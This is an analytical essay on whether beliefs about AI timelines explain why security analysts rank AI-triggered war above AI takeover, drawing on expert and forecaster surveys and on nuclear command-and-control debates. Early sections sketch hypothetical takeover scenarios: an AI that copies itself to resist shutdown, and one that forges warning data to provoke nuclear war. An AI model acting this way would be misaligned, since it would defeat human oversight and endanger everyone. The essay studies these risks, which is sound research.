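# Do AI timelines explain why some experts fear AI-driven war most and others fear AI takeover?

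## War, takeover and the three meanings of a timeline

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence often worry about a war between major powers that AI helps to start or makes far worse, and about a takeover, in which AI systems end up in control. Security analysts, meaning researchers and practitioners in international relations, defence or nuclear policy, have a reputation for fearing war most. Takeover is reputed to be the main fear of alignment researchers, who study how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A popular explanation is that the analysts expect gradual progress in AI, while the alignment researchers expect superhuman systems soon.

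One way to test that explanation is to ask whether a security analyst and an alignment researcher would still rank the two dangers differently if they agreed on how fast AI will advance. No published study appears to have tested this with both groups. The evidence comes from substitutes, such as studies of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), who are not security analysts, though some may reason like them. Because this evidence is indirect, it is important to define terms precisely.

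### The two dangers, and cases that look like both

An AI-triggered war is a war between states that is directly caused by human decisions but would not have happened, or would not have become catastrophic, without developments in AI. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario he calls the "60 Second War". In it, the United States and China are at odds over Taiwan and over the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. They build lethal bioweapons, drone swarms and new kinds of nuclear weapon. Then China invades Taiwan, and the war that follows is worse than a nuclear war would have been. People choose the arms race and the invasion, and the machines do what their owners want throughout.

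An AI takeover happens when AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend gain lasting power over humanity. Suppose a company trains a system to manage its data centres and doesn't notice that the training has also given it a drive to hold on to computing power. The system copies itself onto machines elsewhere, earns money and becomes indispensable to several governments, until nobody can switch it off.

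*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the basic argument for fearing AI takeover into four claims: (1) in the not-too-distant future, some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk; (2) some of those systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals; (3) some of these misaligned systems will seek power as a means to their goals; and (4) their power-seeking will disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. That term covers human extinction and any permanent collapse or loss of humanity's future. Only the first claim is about timing, so a security analyst who came to believe in short timelines could accept it and still reject any of the other three.

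Many scenarios have elements of both AI-driven war and AI takeover. A government might bomb a rival's data centres because it fears that the rival is months away from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. That would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The government might even fear that the rival will lose control of its AI, in which case a worry about takeover would have started the war. An AI system might also forge warning data to provoke a war between two nuclear powers, then take control of what is left.

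These cases can be sorted by whose decisions directly cause the catastrophe. Human leaders ordered the strike on the data centres, so that case is an AI-triggered war, regardless of what the leaders feared. In the story of the forged warning, the catastrophe is humanity's lasting loss of power. The AI system's own decisions cause that loss, with the war as its tool, so the case is a takeover. If the same system provoked the war but was destroyed along with its data centres, the case would count as war, because human commanders gave the launch orders and nobody took over. That verdict is uncomfortable, since a misaligned AI provoked the war, but a rule that traced every catastrophe back to its remotest cause would be much harder to apply.

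*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) already sorts risks by who causes them. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and codes them by whether a human or an AI system made the decision that caused the harm. A third category, "Other", holds the 21% of coded risks whose cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and machines. Slattery and colleagues concede that many real risks arise from such interaction.

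Martin draws a similar line. He sets aside catastrophes in which AI works clearly and directly against its operators' decisions, and studies the rest as consequences of human choices. This helps classify one awkward case, an automated launch system that misreads its sensors and fires. The case belongs with war, because the system has no goal of its own and the last real decision was the human one to let it launch weapons.

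Ranking war first doesn't show that a person expects slow AI progress. Someone who expects superhuman AI within five years, and expects frightened governments to attack each other over it, will rank war first because their timelines are short.

### Arrival date, takeoff speed, date of dominance

"Timelines" is the general word for beliefs about pace, and people use it for several quite different quantities.

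The arrival date is the year in which a forecaster expects AI to reach a stated level of capability, so someone with a single view of the future can give different years for different levels. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two camps of forecasters who disagree about the future of AI settled on a demanding definition of "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked instead about "powerful AI", which outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

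Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the classic definition of takeoff speed. It is the time it takes to go from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both AGI and superintelligence hard to define and prefers to measure progress in physical technology. Her measure assumes that AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a fast view, they would make centuries of progress within months. On the view Cotra attributes to most sceptics, progress would be modestly faster or merely keep its former pace. She suspects that most of the disagreement over AI risk comes down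 to this quantity.

Cotra also notes that a weak definition of AGI can distort the measurement. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will exist in 2045 and agree on every step towards it. One calls a system AGI in 2029 and so reports a takeoff of sixteen years. The other uses a stricter standard, which AI meets in 2043, and reports a takeoff of two years. They seem to disagree about when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts, but they only define AGI differently.

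The date of dominance is the year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding what happens. Rosenberg and colleagues told their participants that AI's influence would have to exceed that of humans by at least as much as human influence exceeded that of every other species in 2023. Dominance need not mean takeover, since people might deliberately hand over most decisions to systems that share their goals. The researchers note that not all their participants would have considered the outcome bad.

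Two hypothetical experts illustrate how far apart these dates can be. Ruth works on nuclear deterrence and Imran on alignment, and both expect AGI in 2035. Imran thinks AGI will quickly automate AI research. He expects superintelligence in 2037 and machine dominance by 2042, with machines running the laboratories, factories and armies. Ruth thinks the AGI of 2035 will do office work very well and without tiring, but that people will still have to build the factories and persuade regulators, and that generals will be reluctant to give up command. She expects superintelligence around 2150 and machine dominance around 2400. In a survey limited to the arrival date of AGI, their timelines would look identical, even though their dates for machine dominance are 358 years apart.

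Ruth and Imran's numbers are invented, but a real study found a similar pattern. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a group worried about AI put the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 at 88%, and a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 90%. Their median dates of dominance were 2045 and 2450. (The two groups may agree less closely than Ruth and Imran, who chose the same year, since one group could be thinking of the 2030s and the other of the 2080s.) *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, lists the reason for the sceptics' long gap between the two milestones as an open question.

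How much the test can show depends heavily on what it holds fixed. Assuming that AI dominates the world by 2045 means assuming most of what a takeover consists of, leaving open only whether the dominant systems have the goals people meant them to have. If Ruth accepted that assumption and moved takeover to the top of her list, the change would therefore show very little. Fixing an arrival date assumes much less, so it makes the test more informative. Fixing takeoff speed assumes more than an arrival date does, but less than AI dominance.

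### Holding timelines fixed

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Most cruxes would change a person's probability estimate only slightly. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone sees a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance that a forecasting question will resolve as yes. A yes would lower their estimate of the catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7) must equal the original 25%, because someone who expects their estimate to move in a particular direction should already have moved it. By the researchers' measure, a question like this is about 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

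To be a crux for a ranking, timelines must also change the order of the risks. If faster AI doubles someone's estimates of both war and takeover, timelines matter a great deal to that person but don't change which risk they rank higher.

A little probability makes the test exact. Sort all futures into "fast" and "slow". Then, for any one person:

P(takeover) = P(takeover | fast) × P(fast) + P(takeover | slow) × P(slow)

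The vertical bar means "given", and the same equation holds for war. Two people can disagree about the left-hand side because they differ over how likely the fast future is or what would happen in it. In its strict form, the timelines explanation is that the two groups disagree only about P(fast) and would agree on the conditional probabilities. Holding timelines fixed means asking both people which danger they would rank first if the fast future were certain, then asking the same about the slow one, which gives a conditional ranking for each future.

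Some people cannot easily follow that instruction. The normal-technology view holds that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and will remain under human control. Its leading proponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agree in the Asterisk essay that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal. They think nobody will build such a system in a laboratory. It would have to develop through long contact with the real world, which limits the pace. If strong AGI did arrive within the decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. Asking them to suppose it means asking them to set aside the model they use to judge other questions about AI, including whether people can keep it under control, so even an honest answer may be close to a guess.

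Everyone faces a milder version of the problem. Cotra observes that people who expect a slow takeoff probably also expect a later start, so a pairing like Ruth's, with AGI in 2035 and superintelligence more than a century afterwards, is somewhat unusual. A person who hears "AGI in 2030" will also fill in other details, such as which country built it and how hurriedly, so two people can accept the same date and imagine different worlds.

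If the test shows both groups ranking takeover first in the fast future and war first in the slow one, timelines would explain the disagreement. The rankings would converge only partly if the analysts' estimate of takeover rose a lot but stayed below their estimate of war, or if the order flipped only when the assumed takeoff was extremely fast. If the rankings didn't converge, the explanation would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from different opinions about whether anyone can control advanced AI. Both risks might also rise together, because a short timeline leaves less time to make AI safe and gives a government that is falling behind a reason to strike early. In that case, beliefs about pace would affect how frightened each group is but might not affect how it ranks the two risks.

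The groups could even move further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a "divergent crux" if learning its answer would, in expectation, leave two people disagreeing more than before. Timelines would be a divergent crux if news of imminent AGI mainly raised the analysts' fear of war and the alignment researchers' fear of takeover.

### How bad, and by when

Even if experts agreed on timelines, how they ranked war and takeover would depend on how much harm they count as a catastrophe. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke found no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe when writing a chapter on military AI. An influential earlier definition had suggested that 10,000 deaths might not qualify and that 10 million would. Maas and colleagues chose one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. A war between great powers could pass that threshold without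 any new technology.

Rosenberg and colleagues set the threshold for existential catastrophe at the other extreme. They require that humanity go extinct, or that world output stay below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count unless the survivors never recovered. A takeover that left eight billion people comfortable but powerless would not count either, although *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* treats disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself. A low threshold therefore gives more weight to war, while a threshold of permanent loss gives more weight to takeover, which is permanent by definition.

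Martin gives each scenario two scores from 1 to 10, one for how likely it is and one for how likely it is to end in existential catastrophe if it happens. He admits that the scores are based on intuition. Keeping them separate at least lets readers see whether two people disagree about the chance of a war or about whether humanity would recover from it.

A risk's rank can change a lot depending on the criterion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, overreliance on AI came 8th of 24 risks when the experts chose their top concerns for 2025–2030, and 20th by severity. Differences in who answered may explain part of this gap, because all the experts chose top concerns but each rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

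The period matters just as much, because changing it can change people's answers without changing their beliefs about AI. If Ruth and Imran are asked which danger is likelier to cause a catastrophe before 2034, both will probably say war, since neither expects AGI until 2035 and nuclear weapons already exist. If the period extends to 2100, Imran switches to takeover but Ruth does not. If it extends to a thousand years, Ruth may switch too, because it then includes AI dominance in 2400.

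Something similar happened among the real forecasters. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their medians for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. But the second question also included lesser harms, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, so the figures don't separate the effect of the longer period from the effect of counting those harms.

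## Whether the two groups rank the risks differently

The timelines explanation assumes that alignment researchers rank takeover above AI-triggered war and that security analysts do the reverse. There is decent evidence for the first claim, though it is six years old, and very little for the second.

### Safety researchers and the five scenarios

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) came close to asking alignment researchers this question directly. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Some recipients worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank whose staff are closer to security analysts than to alignment researchers.

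Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, people die out or lose all influence over the future.
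- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- War: "some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI", causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in a war of that kind.

A sixth option covered everything else. The full wording of the war option comes close to the definition of AI-triggered war given earlier, except that the human actions behind the catastrophe must be deliberate. (An automated launch system that misread its sensors would fit awkwardly, since nobody would have meant to fire.)

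The median respondent gave each of the five scenarios, including war, between 10% and 12.5%, and gave the sixth option 20%. Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median respondent's total for those three was 50%, so safety researchers seem to worry more about AI takeover than about war.

Three medians of at most 12.5% are compatible with a median total of 50% because medians don't add up. If three respondents each put 60% on a different misalignment scenario and nothing on the other two, the median for every scenario is zero, but every respondent's total is 60%. Averages add up, at least roughly, and in this survey the average for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%. The averages for the three misalignment scenarios therefore total between 45% and 54%, compared with at most 18% for war.

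So war ranks level with any single takeover scenario and far below all three combined. The ranking depends on how the risks are divided. War could come first if takeover were split into ten scenarios, and takeover could come first if war were instead split into an invasion of Taiwan, a strike on a data centre and an accidental nuclear exchange. Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions of AI risk. Those discussions had mostly been about misaligned AI, so takeover got three entries and war got one.

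The total is the fairer figure for comparing takeover with war, because a respondent who fears losing control to AI shouldn't have to say how it will happen. The scenario with easy-to-measure goals is arguably not a takeover, since humanity loses only some of its influence, but leaving it out still gives takeover an average of 30% to 36%, about twice the average for war. Takeover loses its lead only if misuse is also counted with war. That would be a reasonable comparison of risks from machines' decisions with risks from humans' decisions, but most misuse is not war between states.

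Half the respondents put 50% or more on the three misalignment scenarios together. If their percentages added up to no more than 100, none of them put more than 50% on war, so at least half of the sample ranked takeover first or level with war. At least one of the others disagreed strongly, putting 70% or more on war. Every other scenario also got 70% or more from at least one respondent.

Respondents' estimates generally varied widely. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more, and that was among the narrower spreads. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey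 again, and advise readers to treat the findings cautiously.

Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of their results, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished paper, describes a slight tendency for people to worry most about their own field. Respondents in government and policy leaned towards war and misuse, and technical respondents towards misalignment. The post puts the difference at something like 10% against 15%, based on graphs it calls hard to read. If policy respondents gave war 15% and each of the three takeover scenarios 10%, takeover would still lead by 30% to 15%. On these rough numbers, a policy background narrows the gap without changing the order. However, everyone in the sample had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so the policy researchers among them may be quite unlike analysts at a defence ministry.

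All these percentages assume that a catastrophe has happened. The same blog post gives the respondents' median probability of an AI catastrophe as about 10%. Multiplying the percentages by that figure gives overall probabilities of roughly 5% for takeover and 1% for AI-triggered war. These estimates are crude because they are products of medians.

The answers may also depend on which disaster respondents expected first. Since joining the field, 69% of them had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have come to expect other scenarios sooner, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. A war that ended civilisation in 2040 would prevent a takeover in 2060. A respondent with long timelines therefore had a reason to give war a larger share, even if they thought a superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever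 it came.

The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and researchers have done little to replace the survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, reports that data are still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It also found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Surveys of AI experts in general are therefore a poor substitute for surveys of alignment researchers.

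### AI and nuclear weapons in the Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the same people forecast the risks from AI and from nuclear weapons on the same scale. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments. They could not pay for accuracy about the year 2100, so for distant questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

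The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on nuclear weapons and a summary on AI that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They cover 88 superforecasters, about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts.

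| Outcome | Superforecasters on AI | Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | AI experts on AI | Nuclear experts on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
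| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' ranking does reverse as the death toll rises. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

The reason is that the two dangers differ in how often a catastrophe becomes an extinction:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

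Dividing the superforecasters' extinction forecasts by their catastrophe forecasts gives a rough value for the last term. It is about 18% for AI and a little under 2% for nuclear weapons. In other words, they seem to have thought that about one AI catastrophe in six would finish humanity off, but only one nuclear catastrophe in 54. (Ratios of medians are only a guide, because the person with the median catastrophe forecast need not be the one with the median extinction forecast.)

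The teams' written arguments fit this pattern. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would bother to target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. AI has no such natural limit, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the forecasters rated it the greater extinction risk because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some participants argued instead that an AI would have little reason to devote so many resources to killing millions of people in remote places.

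Security analysts may tend to think about mass casualties, and alignment researchers about the permanent end of humanity's prospects. If so, these different thresholds of harm could explain some of the reported disagreement, and that part would not depend on the pace of AI progress.

The superforecasters' ranking also depends on the deadline. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. They considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause of a catastrophe at every deadline, though the ratio fell from fifty to one for 2030 to less than two to one for 2100.

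In the two expert columns, each group of specialists forecast its own field, so the columns don't show how either group ranks the risks. The 12% is the AI experts' forecast for AI, and the 8% is the nuclear experts' forecast for nuclear weapons. The nuclear summary also gives forecasts by experts from other fields, who presumably include the AI experts. Their medians for nuclear weapons by 2100 were 8% for a catastrophe and 0.19% for extinction, both below what the AI experts forecast for AI. So the AI experts probably ranked AI above nuclear weapons by either threshold. The summaries give no comparable evidence about the nuclear experts, the group that matters most here.

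Other figures suggest that the ranking depends mainly on what people think of AI. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a reanalysis of the tournament's data, compares the annual extinction risks implied by all participants' forecasts, leaving out those who answered exactly zero. The median risk from AI was about ten times the median risk from nuclear weapons. At the 5th percentile, the nuclear risk was about seven times the AI risk, while at the 95th, the AI risk was more than eleven times the nuclear risk. Forecasts also varied far more for AI, where the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th, than for nuclear weapons, where it was about 5,760 times the 5th. The percentiles were calculated separately for each risk, so they don't show how any one person ranked the two. Still, participants who ranked them differently probably disagreed mostly about AI, since their views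 of nuclear weapons were much closer.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. The forecasters therefore probably differed in how worried they were overall, rather than splitting into one camp alarmed by war and another alarmed by AI.

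### How far nuclear risk stands in for AI-triggered war

A forecast of nuclear catastrophe differs from a forecast of AI-triggered war because it includes wars in which AI plays no part and leaves out wars fought with drone swarms or engineered diseases. The organisers also avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that the questions would cover nuclear attacks by terrorists. The AI questions covered deaths caused by AI, whether or not a misaligned system took power, and the forecasters listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI might kill people. Some nuclear wars that AI helped to start could therefore count as both nuclear and AI catastrophes.

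The nuclear forecast sets an upper limit on the risk of AI-triggered nuclear war. Such wars are a subset of all nuclear catastrophes, so a forecaster who gives nuclear catastrophe 4% can give the AI-triggered kind at most 4%. If all of the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI came from takeover, the most it could contribute, AI-triggered nuclear war would have to make up more than 53% of all nuclear catastrophe risk to rank higher. Someone who thinks AI adds only a little to an existing nuclear danger would rank takeover above AI-triggered war but below nuclear war in general. Some security analysts known for fearing war most may hold this view, fearing war more than takeover without expecting AI to cause it.

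The forecast risk of extinction is higher for AI than for nuclear war, so even if AI caused every nuclear war, nuclear war would not rank first. War could rank first if other kinds of AI-triggered war carried a much larger risk, but the tournament had no separate question about them.

Participants ranked the risks differently again when asked how to allocate resources. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked to allocate the first $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on avoiding catastrophes. Hadshar suggests they may have seen AI as more neglected, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall. So someone who calls AI their top priority may only mean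 that an extra dollar would do the most good there.

After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225%, their forecast for AI in the tournament, to 1%. Among AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. AI already ranked first for extinction, so these answers can't show a change in ranking. A change was possible at the 10% threshold, where nuclear weapons led. If the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen by the same factor, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 9.5%, well above their estimate for nuclear weapons. But assuming AGI might also have raised their estimate for nuclear war, and the published answers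 cover only extinction.

### How much weight the tournament can bear

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and opinions about AI have changed since. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. It estimates that if the superforecasters had raised their forecasts in proportion, they would have given AI about 5% and nuclear weapons 4%, putting AI above nuclear weapons at the lower threshold too. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most of them didn't want to change their minds.

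Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion during the tournament also barely changed the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about a future too distant for them to be proved wrong soon. If so, agreeing on when AGI will arrive might also bring people's rankings of the risks less close together than it logically should.

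The experts were also not typical of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Roughly half the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 13 nuclear experts are too few to represent the nuclear policy field, and experts willing to spend a summer debating human extinction may have had unusual views about it.

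None of this makes the superforecasters' ranking more trustworthy than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in a million") than when it used percentages. An institute staff member expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. But even a fraction of that effect would be much larger than the difference between 0.074% and 0.38%. The order of the two risks is more reliable than the numbers, because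 any distortion probably pushed both in the same direction.

### What security professionals have told pollsters

The closest thing to a regular poll of security analysts is the annual foresight survey of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The newest edition, *Global Foresight 2036*, surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) calls them geopolitics experts, which slightly overstates their expertise. Respondents to the previous edition came from companies, charities and universities as well as governments.

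They are worried about war. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% foresee another world war within ten years, the same share as in its *Welcome to 2035* (2025). They are less gloomy about AI. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 56% expect AI's impact over the decade to be somewhat or very positive, although the share expecting a negative impact has risen by three percentage points.

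Most respondents (58%) expect AGI by 2036, which is the survey's most direct evidence on timelines. This counts against the simplest version of the popular explanation, that security analysts fear war because they think AGI is far off. It doesn't refute the explanation, partly because respondents may have had a modest kind of AGI in mind, and partly because the published percentages don't show who holds which combination of views. The 58% who expect AGI and the 40% who expect a world war add up to less than 100%, so they could be entirely different people. If most of those expecting war doubted that AGI would arrive by 2036, the popular explanation would look fairly plausible.

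These answers don't rank the risks either, because the question about war concerned one terrible event and the question about AI concerned its overall effect. A respondent could expect AI to cure diseases and enrich most countries, call its impact positive, and still consider takeover the worst thing that might happen this century. Also, the world war that 40% expect could begin over Taiwan or Ukraine, with AI playing only a small part.

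The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks a long list of risks by severity, as rated by more than 1,300 surveyed experts, according to a summary by Breached.company. Over the next two years, armed conflict between states ranked 5th and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th. Over ten years, AI rose to 5th and armed conflict dropped out of the top ten.

The rankings for both periods come from the same survey, so a difference between professions can't explain the reversal. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low in the short term because respondents see its dangers as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict. The second possibility makes it hard to compare fear of war with fear of takeover, because a respondent who feared that AI would start a war within two years might well have marked armed conflict as severe, which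 would have pushed AI down the list.

The World Economic Forum's respondents are not mainly security analysts, and "adverse outcomes" of AI could mean almost anything from job losses to loss of control over AI. Their answers nevertheless resemble the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, in that both rank conflict as the greater risk in the near term and AI as the greater risk later. Different time horizons may also explain some of the supposed disagreement between the professions, if defence planners look two years ahead and alignment researchers look fifty.

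### What is known about each group

In 2020, safety researchers ranked AI takeover above AI-triggered war, by a wide margin when all the ways of losing control are counted together. Many still took war seriously, and a few ranked it first. Their views may have changed since, but there is no sign that they now rank war above takeover.

For security analysts, the surveys support the weaker claim that many people in or near the profession expect a major war, and that most of those in the Atlantic Council's sample expect AGI within ten years. They weren't asked in any of these surveys to compare AI-triggered war with takeover, so we can only guess which they fear more. Researchers should be able to find enough specialists to ask. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Open Nuclear Network recruited 110 nuclear experts, more than eight times as many as the Persuasion Tournament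 had, to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

A useful survey would ask both professions for the probability of AI takeover and of AI-triggered war, excluding wars that would have happened anyway. It would ask about at least two death tolls and two deadlines, then repeat the questions with a stated arrival date for AGI. Until someone runs such a survey, the claim that security analysts rank war first rests on what individual analysts have written.

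## The case for ranking war first, and the pace of progress it assumes

Analysts who fear war most can point to dangers that already exist. The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads and China about 600. The two governments distrust each other, and leaders have often misjudged crises even without AI. In this setting, AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by making a few human decisions worse or more hurried. A takeover would require more new developments, above all AI systems able to seize lasting power and inclined to try.

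The argument predates today's chatbots. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a weapon. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quoted an example from a report by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on defence. Nuclear deterrence works only if each side believes it could still strike back after an attack. A state that used AI to track its enemy's missile launchers could undermine that belief, even if the system only seemed capable. The report added that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did, perhaps because its owner might attack and fail to destroy every launcher.

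### Why leaders would keep the launch decision

Researchers have run many simulations in which language models play national leaders. In one, at King's College London, the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, dismisses such results as tests of a situation that won't occur, in which a leader has already handed the decision to a machine or would follow its advice blindly.

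The commentary's reasons are partly technical and partly legal. An AI system in charge of nuclear weapons would have to withstand false data from enemies, which has proved very hard, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

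The author puts the most weight on politics, because technology can improve and governments can ignore laws. Leaders who wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee won't let one decide whether to fight a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public of whom only 3% think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Dictators are even less willing to share power, and China reserves the launch decision for the chairman of its Central Military Commission.

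Armed forces also have little to gain from using AI in nuclear decisions. In conventional war, AI helps them repeatedly find and hit moving targets among hundreds of thousands of objects, but nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military had published found none for nuclear decisions, although a military might well keep such a project secret.

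Refusing to let AI launch weapons doesn't keep it out of the decision, however. A president could keep the sole right to launch and still act on a warning that an AI system had filtered, ranked and summarised. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and a huge number of other military networks feed into them or could, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The association expects AI to spread through these systems over the next decade. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether or how that should happen.

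The author says that the political obstacles will remain however far AI advances. That is true only while leaders can choose whether to use AI. A system that could break into military networks or manipulate the officers who run them could act without a president's permission. So the argument does assume that future AI will remain a tool people can decline to use.

The argument also doesn't address most of the takeover question. The commentary compares nuclear wars started by people with those started by machines. An AI system could gain lasting power over humanity without launching any weapons, for example by becoming indispensable to governments, and the commentary doesn't estimate how likely that is.

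### Arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times

AI may push people towards nuclear war even if it does not start one itself. The first mechanism the AI Frontiers commentary describes is an arms race, in which one country invests in AI to feel safer, its rival feels threatened and invests more, and both end up less secure.

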